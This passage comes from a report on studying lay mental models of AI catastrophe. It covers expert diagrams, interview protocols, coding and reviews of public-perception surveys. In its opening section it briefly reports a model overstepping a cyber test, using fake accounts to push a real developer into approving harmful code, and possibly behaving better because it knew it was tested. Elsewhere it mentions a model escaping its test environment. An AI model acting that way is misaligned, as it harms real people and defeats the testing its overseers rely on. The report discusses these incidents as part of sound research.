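| * | LeCun expects gradual progress; Yampolskiy expects systems that keep improving and eventually modify themselves | Dated forecasts of AI abilities, checked every year; measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research |
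| A | LeCun says AI won't want to dominate unless people build that in; Carlsmith says power helps with almost any goal | Whether more capable models, trained for varied and harmless goals, more often grab resources or resist being switched off |
| B | Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute differ over why newer models behave better in tests | The same model's behaviour in tests it recognises and in tests it can't tell from real use |
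| C | LeCun expects good AI systems to stop rogue ones; Yampolskiy says an existential disaster allows no second chance | Exercises that set defending AI systems against stronger attackers; records of how quickly people contain real incidents |

The asterisk is on a box because LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree about how fast progress will be. They could both accept the arrow below the box, which means that faster progress leaves less time to prepare defences. Forecasts account for about a quarter of the root disagreements in the podcast study, and a diagram that marked only arrows would omit them. There is already some evidence on the speed of progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judges it plausible that the company's July models had crossed its early-warning threshold for AI that automates research.

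Link B comes from a real incident. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked a model called Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes how it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve harmful code. Anthropic and the institute agree that newer models behaved better, but disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models were aware of being tested. If it was awareness, good test results would be weaker evidence of how a model behaves once it is in use.

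The same incident fits both sides' views on link A. A sceptic can point out that the model was doing a task people had given it and had no goals of its own. Carlsmith's supporters can reply that they predict this sort of behaviour, in which a model oversteps limits to finish an assigned task. An experiment would have to distinguish these readings, for example by checking whether a model acquires access or resources that its task doesn't need.

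Link C may never be settled. Exercises and small incidents can show whether defences work against today's systems, and a long run of successes should reassure people somewhat. But Yampolskiy's argument is about an attacker far more capable than any the defenders have faced, and no past record covers that case. The unmarked arrows also rest on the assumptions that testers have proper access to the model, without which they can't catch much, and that someone has the power to stop the release if they catch a problem.

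Whether the reader needs all these marks depends on what the law would cost, as it did for the pause and the reporting rule. In an invented example, a worried expert gives a 50% chance that AI seeks power, thinks tests would catch a fifth of such cases, and expects defences to fail against 30% of the rest. The law would then cut the risk of lasting loss of control from 15% (0.5 × 0.3) to 12%. A sceptical expert gives a 2% chance that AI seeks power, thinks tests would catch four-fifths of such cases, and expects defences to fail against 5% of the rest, so the law would cut the risk from 0.1% to 0.02%.

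If a catastrophe would cost 100, the law is worth 3 to the first expert and 0.08 to the second. Both should support it if it costs 0.05, but only the first should if it costs 1. Most of the difference comes from link A, whether AI would seek power at all, where their estimates differ by a factor of 25. They also differ by a factor of six on the defences, and by a factor of four in the opposite direction on the tests, because the second expert trusts tests more. A leaflet about the more expensive law should therefore give most of its space to link A.

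## Interviewing people about AI and coding their answers

People writing a leaflet about whether AI would seek power first need to know what their readers already think. Some readers may never have considered the question, and others may have taken an answer from a film. Interviews can reveal these beliefs, but an interviewer can also change them. For example, asking someone how AI might escape human control suggests to them that it might.

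In their handbook, Morgan and colleagues tell interviewers to get people talking at length while introducing as few of their own ideas and terms as possible. They also say the expert model should be largely finished before the interviews, because the interviewer uses it to decide which topics to cover.

### From an open question to a set of cards

An interview begins with a question that does little more than name the subject. The climate-change interviews of the early 1990s opened with "tell us about climate change". The interviewer then follows up only on what the person has raised, as Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom (2013) explain in *Assessing what to address in science communication*. A typical prompt is "can you tell me more about that?", and the interviewer waits if the person is searching for a word. Once the person has nothing to add, the interviewer asks more directly about parts of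 the expert model that have not come up, such as ways to reduce the harm, and about what certain expert terms mean to the person.

Asking the direct questions first would hide some mistakes. Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom give the example of smart meters, which record a home's electricity use at short intervals so that the company can charge more at peak times. When interviewers asked people what they had heard about the meters, they spoke favourably but expected the meters to show how much electricity each appliance used and to suggest savings. If the interviewers had asked about peak pricing early on, people would have learned what the meters were for, and the researchers would have missed the misconception.

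Some interviews end with a task in which people sort cards or pictures. *Children's Mental Models of Prenatal Development* found that drawing a picture affected how children answered a later questionnaire, apparently because it made them work out a view on the spot. This is a reason to leave the sorting task until last. The timing of an interview had no such effect, but all the children in that experiment drew before they answered the questionnaire, so drawing may already have produced most of the effect an interview would have had.

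Lazo, Kinnell and colleagues (1999), in *Expert and Lay Mental Models of Ecosystems*, gave ecologists cards with one concept on each. The ecologists arranged the cards, added missing ones, removed unnecessary ones and drew the connections between them. To check whether the printed cards were producing the answers, the researchers gave the last ecologist they interviewed blank cards, and got a similar result. The check was weak because it involved only one person, and because an ecologist is less likely than a lay person to pick up ideas from a card.

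A fixed set of cards also limits what people can express. *Evaluating the Application of the Mental Model Mapping Tool (M-Tool)* compared ordinary interviews with maps that people built from a fixed set of concepts. Only 12 of the 554 coded interview statements, about 2%, concerned a concept outside the set. The share would probably be larger for AI catastrophe, where people might think of anything from chatbots to drones, so the set should include blank cards.

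Specialists can be poor interviewers, as Granger Morgan's engineering students discovered with radon. An AI researcher who hears an interviewee say that a chatbot looks up every answer in a giant database will find it hard not to correct the mistake. Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom advise interviewers to sound encouraging even when someone is wrong, and to offer information only at the end of the interview.

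They also advise against using focus groups to study individuals' beliefs in depth, because people tend to hold back beliefs that others in the group don't share. Someone who thinks that AI systems are already conscious may not want to say so to a room of strangers. The focus groups that Seismic and Engagious ran can therefore show which arguments are well received in a group, but they may have missed some unusual beliefs.

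### A protocol for AI catastrophe

An invitation can reveal the subject before the interview starts. Lazo and colleagues advertised in a local newspaper for people to discuss "local policy issues" without mentioning ecosystems. A team studying AI catastrophe could invite people to talk about new technology, because an advertisement about the dangers of AI would attract worried people and give them time to read up. Since the topic may upset some participants, the interviewer should tell everyone that they can skip a question or stop without losing their payment. Some of Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom's collaborators feared that people would take advantage of this, but Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom saw no sign of it in many years of interviewing.

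The interview itself might run like this:

1. "Tell me what comes to mind when you think about artificial intelligence."
2. "What were you picturing when you said that?"
3. "Can you tell me more about that?" and "How would that come about?", repeated for each idea the person raises.
4. "What effects, if any, do you expect AI to have on the world?" and then "What is the worst effect, if any, that you think it could have?"
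5. "What could make that more likely, or less likely?" and "Who, if anyone, could do something about it?"
6. Questions on parts of the diagram that the person has not mentioned, such as "What happens, as far as you know, before a company releases a new AI system?"
7. "Some people talk about losing control of AI. What would that mean to you?"
8. Pictures of a data centre, a phone, a laboratory, a soldier, a parliament and an off switch, with some blank cards. "Which of these have anything to do with what we've been discussing, and why?"
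9. "What haven't I asked about that matters to you?"

The fifth step borrows from *Differences in perceived sources of uncertainty in natural hazards science advice* (2024), a New Zealand study of where people think uncertainty in natural hazards science comes from. The interviewers did not define uncertainty. Participants wrote their ideas on sticky notes, grouped them and drew any links they saw. The interviewers asked only those who got stuck what might increase or decrease the uncertainty.

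Asking about the worst effect pushes people further than they might have gone alone, but without that question, someone who thinks first of chatbots could talk for an hour and never mention catastrophe. The team should therefore record when each idea came up. If four of 20 people say without prompting that an AI system might resist being switched off, and 11 more say so after a question about switching it off, reporting only the total of 15 would make the idea look much more familiar than it is.

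Small changes of wording can also put ideas into people's heads:

| Wording to avoid | Idea it supplies | Safer question |
|---|---|---|
| "How could AI cause human extinction?" | The harm is that everyone dies | "What is the worst effect, if any, that AI could have?" |
| "How might an AI takeover happen?" | AI wants power | "How would that come about?" |
| "How could terrorists use AI?" | AI is a tool, and the danger comes from bad people | "Who or what would cause that?" |
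| "What should the government do to make AI safe?" | AI is unsafe, and the government can fix it | "Who, if anyone, could do something about it?" |

The word "takeover" implies that AI would seek power, which experts disagree about. Asking only about terrorists favours the view that the danger comes from people misusing AI. "Extinction" excludes the fear of a permanent dictatorship that relies on AI, and it may also convince a sceptical participant that the interviewer is a crank. The interviewer can still use these words near the end if the team plans to put them in the leaflet and wants to know how people understand them.

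### What people picture when they hear "AI"

People use "AI" for many different things, whereas radon is one gas. *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, from the newsletter Second Raven, describes a test with 500 US adults on 30 October 2025. They first said whether they agreed with an Ipsos poll statement that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks. Half agreed and 20% disagreed. An AI interviewer then asked what they had been picturing. Most had thought mainly of tools such as ChatGPT or Gemini. Others had thought of search algorithms, fitness trackers or medical tools, and some of something futuristic that they didn't use.

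Only 36% had considered any effects on society, such as lost jobs or surveillance. In this group, 31% agreed with the statement and 39% disagreed. Among those who had considered only effects on individuals, 62% agreed and 10% disagreed.

Second Raven concludes that what people had in mind entirely determined their answers. The test can't show this, because the interviewer asked for explanations afterwards, and someone who already disliked AI may have mentioned jobs to justify that answer. A better test would be to ask a random half of the respondents to think about society before they answered.

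People picture different things when they talk about AI, which makes their answers harder to interpret. Someone who says "AI isn't dangerous" may be thinking of a fitness tracker or of a system that runs a power grid, and the statement means something different in each case. People may also switch between the two during an interview, so the interviewer should ask more than once what they are picturing.

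Beliefs about AI also go out of date quickly. In *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, a proposal for a 2027 workshop, Sanchez, Yun and colleagues point out that people's mental models keep changing as they use a system, and that systems increasingly act for people across files, applications and websites. Five years ago, for example, hardly anyone needed a belief about which files a coding agent could read. Now a programmer who wrongly thinks that an agent can't read certain files may accidentally send secrets to another company.

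News can change beliefs even faster, as the Hugging Face incident seemed to do in the Engagious focus groups. A team that interviewed ten people before such a story broke and ten afterwards would in effect have two very small samples. Teams should therefore try to finish their interviews within a few weeks, and record the date of each one and which recent events the person mentioned.

### How many interviews are enough

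Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom think that 10 to 15 interviews are often enough to capture the most common beliefs. *Know What to Do If You Encounter a Flash Flood* used 26, with members of the public in Boulder, Colorado. The right number depends on how rare a belief the team wants to catch. The calculation for the radon belief works for any other. If a share p of the audience holds a belief and mentions it, the chance of hearing it at least once in n random interviews is

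1 − (1 − p)^n

| Share who hold the belief | 10 interviews | 20 interviews | 30 interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 97% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 10% | 65% | 88% | 96% |
| 5% | 40% | 64% | 79% |
| 1% | 10% | 18% | 26% |

Twenty interviews give an 88% chance of hearing a belief that 10% of people hold, and thirty give a 96% chance. But a team usually wants to find every such belief. If there are ten and they occur independently, the chance of hearing all ten is only about 27% with twenty interviews and 65% with thirty.

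People don't mention everything they believe in an interview. If 10% of people hold a belief but only half of them mention it, it is as hard to find as a belief that 5% hold and always mention. The chance of hearing it at least once in 20 interviews falls from 88% to 64%. Patient follow-up questions can therefore help as much as extra interviews.

Researchers often stop when new interviews produce no new beliefs, a point they call saturation. A short run without new beliefs is weak evidence of saturation, because three interviews in a row will miss a belief held by 10% of people about 73% of the time. This figure assumes a random sample, but 20 friends of the researchers may all have learned about AI from the same podcast. Researchers would do better to recruit a mix of heavy AI users, people who avoid AI and people whose jobs it threatens.

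The team still needs the confirmatory survey to learn how common a belief is. If two of 20 interviewees mention it, the true share could plausibly be from 1% to 32%.

### Coding the transcripts

Coding means marking which ideas each person expressed. Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom recommend that at least two coders independently check every transcript for the concepts in the expert model. The coders also add codes for ideas missing from the model, especially if these point to a decision the experts had not considered. Specialists also read the transcripts and highlight possible misunderstandings. Omissions can be as useful as errors. In interviews about childhood vaccination, for example, people talked about protecting the vaccinated child but not about how widespread vaccination protects everyone else.

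The 1992 radon study by Bostrom and colleagues used five categories for beliefs, which Lazo and colleagues list. Some examples for AI might be:

- a misconception: "A person at the company types the chatbot's answers"
- a peripheral belief, which is correct but not very relevant: "The first chatbot dates from the 1960s"
- an indiscriminate belief, which is correct but imprecise: "AI can be dangerous if people aren't careful"
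- a background belief: "Companies want to make money"
- a valuation: "No machine should decide who lives"

AI catastrophe needs a sixth category for statements about contested links, such as "AI will never have goals of its own".

The team trains its coders on practice interviews and measures how often they agree. Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom consider 70% agreement relatively good for a complex scheme, but researchers usually correct the figure for chance. Suppose two coders each find "AI deceives its testers" in one of 20 transcripts, but not in the same one. They agree on the other 18, or 90%, but never on where the idea appears. Corrected for chance, their agreement is about zero. If coders keep confusing two concepts, such as AI deceiving its testers and AI hiding its abilities, the team can merge them.

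### One person, two scores

Malsch and colleagues name three measures for comparing mental models: completeness, similarity and specificity. Researchers calculate them in different ways. In a simple version, completeness is the share of the expert model's boxes that a person mentions. Similarity is the overlap between the ideas of two people or groups. Specificity is the share of a person's ideas that are detailed rather than general.

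In an invented example, a woman called Dana names eight ideas in her interview. Six appear on a 20-box diagram of loss of control: companies hurry to beat their rivals, they skip tests, AI becomes smarter than people, it tricks its testers, it copies itself onto other computers, and people lose control of it. Her other two ideas are that a government could use AI to watch its critics and that a company could use it to sway elections. These appear only on a second 20-box diagram, which covers misuse by institutions.

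| | Loss-of-control diagram | Institutional-misuse diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes Dana mentions | 6 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Completeness | 30% | 10% |
| Share of her ideas on the diagram | 6 of 8, or 75% | 2 of 8, or 25% |

Dana's answers are the same in both columns. A team that had drawn only the second diagram would conclude that she knows very little about how AI could cause a catastrophe, and might write her a leaflet about surveillance. To avoid this, coders can mark each transcript once against a list that combines the boxes of all the diagrams with any new ideas from the interviews. The team can then calculate and publish a score for each diagram.

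Completeness also depends on how finely the experts divided their subject. If they merged the 20 boxes on loss of control into ten broader ones, and Dana's six ideas fell into five of them, her score would rise from 30% to 50%. Every box counts equally in the score, although for a decision about a testing law, "they skip tests" probably matters more than several other boxes combined.

To calculate similarity, suppose a man names six ideas, four of which Dana also named. Together they have named ten different ideas, so their similarity is 4 out of 10, or 40%. Sorting tasks need a different calculation. *Exploring healthcare providers' mental models of the infection prevention "patient zone"* had staff sort items as inside or outside the area around a patient that matters for hygiene. It measured similarity by how often people agreed on each item, and accuracy by how many agreed with both experts.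 The researchers also coded people's reasons, which is worth copying because someone can sort an item correctly for a bad reason.

Five of Dana's eight ideas are fairly specific, such as AI copying itself onto other computers. The other three (AI becoming cleverer than people, getting out of hand and swaying elections) are general, so her specificity is 63%. Another coder might well call swaying elections specific, which would raise the figure to 75%.

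These scores don't show how Dana connects her ideas. Oregon Sea Grant's *Mental Models Interviewing* compares a mental model to a model aeroplane in a box and advises interviewers to find out how a person thinks the pieces fit together. If Dana thinks AI gets out of hand because companies skip tests, a testing law should appeal to her. She may consider the same law useless if she thinks AI will trick any tester. Coders should therefore record the links people make between ideas as well as the ideas they mention.

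The choice of measure can also change the result. *How analyzing mental maps fail* applied several common methods to maps by 30 graduate students and got inconsistent answers. A leaflet writer can manage without a total score, because a list of the important ideas that people missed or got wrong is more useful.

### Using AI to ask the questions

Interviews take so much time that researchers look for shortcuts. *How Dutch orthopedic healthcare professionals perceive antibiotic resistance* used open-ended questionnaires instead of interviews because the staff were busy. But with a questionnaire, researchers can't ask a person to explain a puzzling answer.

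An AI interviewer can ask follow-up questions, and it can talk to hundreds of people. In 500 interviews like Second Raven's, the chance of hearing a belief that only 1% of people hold is over 99%, compared with 18% in 20 interviews. But the research team has less control over what the interviewer says, and Second Raven explains little about how the follow-up questions were controlled. If a person says "it might get out of hand" and the AI replies "so you're worried about losing control of AI?", coders can learn almost nothing from a "yes" because the AI suggested the answer.

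Being interviewed by an AI about AI may also remind people of chatbots, which could partly explain why so many of Second Raven's respondents reported picturing ChatGPT or similar tools. It may also make some people more polite about the technology and others more suspicious. A team could test for these effects by randomly assigning some participants to a human interviewer who uses the same questions. It could also restrict the AI to a fixed list of neutral follow-ups and have someone check a sample of transcripts for terms that the AI used before the participant did.

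Language models can help with the coding as well. *Stumbling Our Way Through Finding a Better Prompt* (2024) discusses the benefits and difficulties of using GPT-4 to identify engineering lecturers' mental models of assessment. A team could use a newer model as one of its two coders, after comparing its codes with a person's on the practice interviews. The team should pay particular attention to vague answers, because a model trained on a lot of writing about AI risk might code "it gets out of hand" as a belief that AI seeks power when the speaker only meant that people would use it too much.

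## What studies of lay thinking about AI have found

Researchers have interviewed members of the public about AI, though mostly about chatbots, cars and public services rather than catastrophe. The project closest to the mental-models method is by the FrameWorks Institute, a US non-profit that studies how to explain social issues to the public. The project began with interviews in 2020 and led to published advice in 2026.

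### Eleven experts and 25 members of the public

The FrameWorks Institute's *Communicating about the Social Implications of AI* describes one-hour interviews with 11 researchers and advocates in August and September 2020. Four were generalists, and the other seven specialised in predictive algorithms for policing, child welfare or health care. These algorithms use past data to estimate, for example, where crimes will occur or which child may end up in foster care. The team also reviewed published research and discussed its own conclusions with people in the field for 90 minutes.

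*Communicating About the Social Implications of AI* (Conklin, L'Hôte and colleagues, 2021) presents a "field story" that serves as its expert model. The field story is a set of key ideas rather than an influence diagram. One idea is that algorithms can repeat the discrimination in their data. In the paper's example, if police have arrested Black people more often because of racism, an algorithm trained on the arrest records will send more officers to Black neighbourhoods. The field story doesn't cover loss of control or biological weapons, because the expert interviews concentrated on predictive algorithms.

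In October 2020 the team interviewed 25 members of the public for about two hours each. The interviewers asked open questions about technology and AI, then turned to two of the three specialist fields. If 10% of people hold a belief and would mention it, interviews with 25 randomly chosen people have a 93% chance of turning it up at least once. But FrameWorks was looking for assumptions that Americans share, so it normally reported only those it found in a large majority of interviews. The published findings may therefore omit an unusual route to catastrophe that someone described. The sample was also well educated, and only one person had not gone beyond high school.

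### What people assumed

Conklin and colleagues group the public's assumptions into five obstacles for anyone trying to explain the field story:

- People use "AI" for any impressive new device, such as a fitness tracker, and overlook familiar uses such as search engines.
- They know that data go into an algorithm and answers come out, but not what happens in between. They often think of prediction as a way of seeing the future.
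- They ask whether AI will replace humans, and pay little attention to how humans design and use it.
- They put AI's errors down to "glitches", and think its unequal effects depend on what people can afford.
- They blame harm on "bad actors" who misuse a tool that is otherwise objective and well meant.

Some people talked about robots taking over, though Alexa and Fitbit came to mind more readily. They reasoned that AI keeps improving, so it will eventually surpass human abilities and may then take control. Unlike Carlsmith's chain, this account has no step between ability and power in which a system acquires a goal that its makers didn't intend. An interviewer studying catastrophe should therefore ask "How would that come about?" when someone makes this leap, because the person may have an unstated view about motives.

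People who have discussed AI in public for years sometimes fill the same gap with a film plot. In the podcast study *Why They Disagree*, four speakers told versions of a story in which AI gains autonomy or escapes control, turns hostile like Skynet or Frankenstein's creature, and attacks its makers. Others gave quite different accounts, including one in which a superintelligent system thinks so differently from people that they don't recognise what it is doing until it dominates them. An interviewer who hears "AI takes over" can't tell which of these the person means.

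Whether a lay belief counts as a gap depends on the expert model it is compared with, as the belief about bad actors shows. Conklin and colleagues treat this belief as an obstacle because it distracts people from discrimination in the data and from companies' incentives. If the expert model were instead a diagram of someone using AI to make a biological weapon, the same belief would match its first box.

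Interviewees also mostly welcomed surveillance. One suggested implanting "AI chips" in children at risk of abuse so that social workers could monitor them constantly. Few mentioned the danger of a "Big Brother" society, an omission that would matter to a team studying how a government might use AI to hold power permanently. However, the interviewers had asked about crime and child abuse, where surveillance has an obvious appeal. Interviewees worried more about privacy when they thought of companies making money from their data.

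These findings come from interviews held two years before the release of ChatGPT, so they may not describe people today. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) summarises interviews with 25 members of the US public and 20 AI experts, which Jensen and colleagues published the same year. Both groups emphasised that AI reflects the values and biases of its creators. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding that people consider AI objective. Opinions may have changed after 2020, or people may hold both beliefs and express one or the other depending on the question.

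More recent focus groups help explain where such beliefs come from. Li, Kim and Lou (2026), in *Into the black box*, found that people work out how chatbots function by interpreting terms such as "machine learning", trying the chatbots out and comparing them with familiar objects. The climate-change interviewees who took "greenhouse" literally did something similar. A leaflet writer should therefore check what readers infer from a technical term, even one they say they have heard before.

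### A definition that calmed people

From 2022 to 2024, the FrameWorks Institute team tested ways of changing these assumptions with 8,255 people, by its own count. Its methods supplement describes 100 short interviews, a pilot survey of 250 people, six focus groups with 36 participants in total, and three survey experiments with 7,867 participants. The team published its advice in *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026).

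That brief reduces the public's assumptions to four: AI is a helpful innovation, it is opposed to humans, it is a consumer product, and any harm comes from bad actors. To counter them, it recommends defining AI as a computer process for "identifying patterns in large amounts of data". Communicators can then add that it "isn't aware or conscious like humans are".

According to FrameWorks, the addition lessened people's fears of an AI takeover. Some participants in the focus groups and interviews had argued that AI thinks for itself and might one day take over human societies. They seemed reassured when they read that it has no consciousness, and the conversation moved on to how humans control it. (Whether this corrected a mistake is a separate question, since Carlsmith's argument doesn't require a conscious AI.)

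The evidence for this effect is limited. The brief doesn't report how many people were reassured or how long the effect lasted. In a focus group, one person's relief can also influence the others. The survey experiments could have tested the effect more firmly, but FrameWorks didn't ask about takeover in them. The closest questions were whether AI can develop a consciousness and whether it needs humans.

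The pilot survey asked people to rate nine statements about AI, showed them one of five similar definitions and then repeated the statements. Their understanding improved on average, and 21% said their understanding had changed. But everyone read a definition, so part of the improvement could have come from answering the same questions twice. One of the nine statements, that AI is designed to search for patterns in data, nearly repeats the definition. Agreeing with it shows that a person read the definition, but not that they could use it to judge a new case.

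The later experiments were better designed because they randomly assigned some people to read nothing. Two messages about the humans who choose data, write programs and check results lowered agreement that AI doesn't need humans by roughly 4% and 6%. Only one of those differences was statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Comparing a message with no message also can't show that the recommended wording works better than another short text about AI. The last experiment tested 14 messages. If the researchers compared each with the control group on, say, five outcomes, they would make 70 comparisons and could expect three or four to be significant by chance.

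Some of the wording is out of date. One tested message was that humans are needed to interpret AI's results and put them to use. This fits a program that gives a social worker a risk score better than it fits a coding agent that changes files by itself or the OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment. FrameWorks acknowledges that its definition leaves out technical details but defends it as a simple starting point for lay readers, which is reasonable for a leaflet about biased data.

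FrameWorks wanted people to think about injustice and regulation, so it counted a loss of interest in "dystopian" fears as progress. A team trying to inform decisions about catastrophe would have to treat the same effect as a possible fault and watch for it. If a leaflet on loss of control opened with this definition, some readers might stop worrying before they had read any evidence.

### Drivers and developers in Singapore

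Ho and Goh (2025), in *Explicating multiple dimensions of public's and technology developers' mental models*, studied how people think about the AI in self-driving vehicles. The research team's announcement, *New pub on mental models of AI in AVs in TRF*, describes seven focus groups in Singapore with drivers, non-drivers and technology developers.

The mental models of all three groups, public and specialist alike, included the benefits of future transport services that use self-driving vehicles. The groups differed mainly in the risks they saw in the technology itself and in its effects on society. People would therefore have learned little from a message explaining the benefits.

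Comparing the public with developers is close to what a mental-models team does, but developers are an imperfect standard. They know how a self-driving vehicle detects a pedestrian, but perhaps not how such vehicles would affect taxi drivers or the cost of travel. They also have an interest in the technology's success. Ho and Goh did not go on to measure how common the beliefs were or to test a message.

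Self-driving vehicles are also an easier subject than catastrophe, because a driver has direct experience of roads and can picture a crash.

### Ratings of 71 possible futures

Brauner and colleagues compared 1,100 members of the German public with 119 academic AI experts. A peer-reviewed version, *Charting the AI perception gap* (2026), appeared in *AI & Society*. The researchers wrote 71 short statements about AI in ten years' time, such as "AI creates many jobs", and gave each person a random 15. Participants rated how likely, risky and useful each development would be, and whether it would be good or bad. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from −100 to +100.

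On average, the experts expected more of these developments to happen, saw less risk in them and viewed them more favourably. Two of the statements come close to the definition of AI catastrophe, and a third describes a familiar route to it:

| In ten years, AI... | Likelihood: experts | Likelihood: public |
|---|---|---|
| destroys humanity | −76 | −20 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24 | +18 |
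| considers humans as a threat | −47 | −12 |

The public thought all three more likely than the experts did. Each person rated only 15 statements, so about 25 experts and 230 members of the public rated each one. With so few ratings, gaps of a few points mean little, but the smallest of these three gaps is 35 points. More than half the experts worked in Germany, and 11 of the 119 reported only basic knowledge of AI, so they can't represent the whole field.

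Brauner and colleagues use the phrase "mental models", but their survey's ratings don't show how a person thinks AI works. A person might expect AI to become uncontrollable because it will resist its operators, because companies will ignore the law, or because anyone will be able to download it, and each of these beliefs could lead to the same rating. The researchers acknowledge that the survey doesn't capture people's reasons and that it measured quick emotional reactions more than careful thought.

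The public's ratings of how good or bad each development would be suggest that many people answered quickly or loosely. They rated the destruction of humanity (−43) as slightly less bad than an AI that "knows everything about me" (−47). Participants were asked to assume that each development had happened, so doubts about its likelihood can't explain why the two scores are so close. A typical participant finished the survey in less than ten minutes, which leaves under eight seconds for each of the 75 ratings. Some may not have taken "destroys humanity" literally, which an interviewer could have checked by asking what they were picturing.

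The study still suggests that the belief that people will lose control of AI is common enough in Germany to include in an interview guide, and that experts and the public may disagree about it more than about most other subjects.

### Extinction in people's own words

In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults an open question about which three things were most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. About 9% named AI unprompted, after adjustment to match the British population. Far more named climate change (58%), nuclear and similar weapons (42%), pandemics (37%), or asteroids and other cosmic events (25%). Similar surveys found that about 7% of Americans and 11% of Dutch people named AI.

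About 17% of British people chose AI from a list of possible causes in a 2023 YouGov poll, compared with about 9% who named it in answer to the open question. The gap is wider as a share of answers, because most people gave three answers to the open question but seem to have picked only about two from the list. AI therefore made up about 3% of the open answers (9 in every 300) and 8.5% of the choices from the list (17 in every 200).

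Rethink Priorities suggests two explanations for why people may not mention the danger of AI unprompted. They may not think of it by themselves but find it plausible when somebody mentions it, or they may think of it and fear looking silly. A leaflet for people who have never considered the danger needs to explain how it could happen, while one for people who are embarrassed may mainly need to show that serious people discuss it. A patient interviewer could find out which explanation applies to a person, but researchers cannot tell from either survey.

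Even the 9% figure is little evidence of how people expect AI to cause extinction, because the researchers counted any mention of robots or artificial intelligence, including the single word "AI". They put engineered viruses and nuclear war in other categories, so a person who feared that terrorists would use AI to design a virus might have written only "man-made virus" and not been counted in the 9%.

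Like the AI researchers who named a different main worry, people who left AI out may still take the danger seriously. In an earlier Rethink Priorities survey, Americans' median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 15%, although the most common answer was about 1%.

Rethink Priorities analysed the open-ended answers of the 26% of people in a survey who disagreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. The most common reason, which 36% of them gave, was that other problems mattered more, particularly climate change. Some (23%) rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, though some of these accepted that it might do other harm. Disagreement was therefore often about priorities, and more information about how AI might escape control wouldn't address the objection of someone who thinks climate change is more urgent.

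All these figures may be out of date. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic in September 2026, when millions of people learned that leading AI researchers routinely estimate the chance of human extinction. Repeating the British survey question now might produce a figure well above 9%, at least for a while.

### A thousand spoken answers

*Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), by the polling firm Slingshot Strategies, collected longer answers. From 23 March to 3 April 2026, 1,087 US adults heard questions about AI and recorded spoken replies, which the firm transcribed and sorted.

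The first question asked how people felt about artificial intelligence. The largest group, 33%, were worried but had mixed feelings. Their most common worries were weak regulation, lost jobs and misinformation. A few people said that even AI's builders don't seem to be in control of it, which is the closest the published summary of this question comes to mentioning loss of control. But people can fully answer "how do you feel?" without explaining what they think will happen, so the question could easily miss a detailed belief about catastrophe.

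Later questions gave respondents much more of the answer. Slingshot asked about existential risk by quoting Elon Musk's claim that AI is far more dangerous than nuclear warheads, then asking whether people trusted Musk to manage the risk. A majority did not. The answers show whether people trust Musk, but not whether they fear extinction, since people who fear it and people who find the idea absurd could both have said no.

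The answers about war show how much such details matter. When the question described Anthropic's refusal to let the military use its AI for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, most respondents opposed AI in warfare. When another question described the military's use of AI to identify over 2,000 targets in Iran at unprecedented speed, support was the most common position. Some opponents mentioned the bombing of a girls' school, which the question had left out. The questions concerned different uses of AI, so people could answer them differently without contradicting themselves, but asking only one would have given a misleading picture of public opinion.

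Recorded speech could still be very useful to a mental-models team that asked neutral questions and followed up on the answers, because people say more than they would type.

### Messages without interviews

Some researchers have tested messages without first interviewing lay people. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, studied the use of chatbots for health information and took the risks from published lists compiled by specialists. They drew on the mental-models approach for the idea that a warning should fit readers' decisions and help them understand how a risk arises.

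Researchers randomly assigned 500 US adults to five groups. One group saw only the usual disclaimer that AI can make mistakes. The other four read cards about individual risks, either general or health-related. Two of those four also learned why the risks arise, for example, that a chatbot generates text from probabilities.

Reading the cards reduced trust in chatbots from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, and the health-specific cards reduced it most. But readers of the cards were no more confident about when to rely on a chatbot than people who saw the usual warning (3.85 against 3.97). The explanations of how chatbots work had no statistically significant effect on either measure.

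This result is mildly disappointing for the mental-models approach, which is based on the idea that explaining causes helps people decide. But it doesn't fully test the method, because nobody had found out which causes readers misunderstood. Confidence is also an odd measure of success, because readers who learn that chatbots can be wrong in ways that are hard to notice have good reason to be less sure when to trust one. Zhou and colleagues did not test whether readers could tell suitable uses from unsuitable ones, which would have been more informative.

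One evaluation, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), surveyed the audience of a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026 about how large they thought the existential risk from AI was, how confident they were and how much priority the risk deserved. People who choose to attend such a talk are unlikely to represent the public, and the survey did not begin with interviews about how attendees thought a catastrophe would happen.

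### Which steps each study carried out

No published study appears to have carried out all five steps for AI catastrophe. FrameWorks came closest to the full method, but it studied a different subject and wrote messages without first surveying how common its interviewees' assumptions were. Researchers who asked about extinction had no expert model to compare the answers with.

| Study and subject | Expert model | Lay interviews | Survey of beliefs | Message | Evaluation |
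|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrameWorks: social effects of AI | Key ideas, no diagram | Yes, 25 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ho and Goh: self-driving vehicles | Developers' views | Focus groups | No | No | No |
| Li and colleagues: chatbots | No | Focus groups | No | No | No |
| Brauner and colleagues: AI in ten years | Experts' ratings only | No | Ratings, without causes | No | No |
| Rethink Priorities: causes of extinction | No | One written question | Counts of the answers | No | No |
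| Slingshot: AI in general | No | Recorded answers | Counts of the answers | No | No |
| Trippenbach and colleagues: AI risks, including extinction | No | Focus groups | Levels of concern | Yes, 18 | Appeal only |
| Zhou and colleagues: health chatbots | Published lists of risks | No | No | Yes | Trust and confidence |
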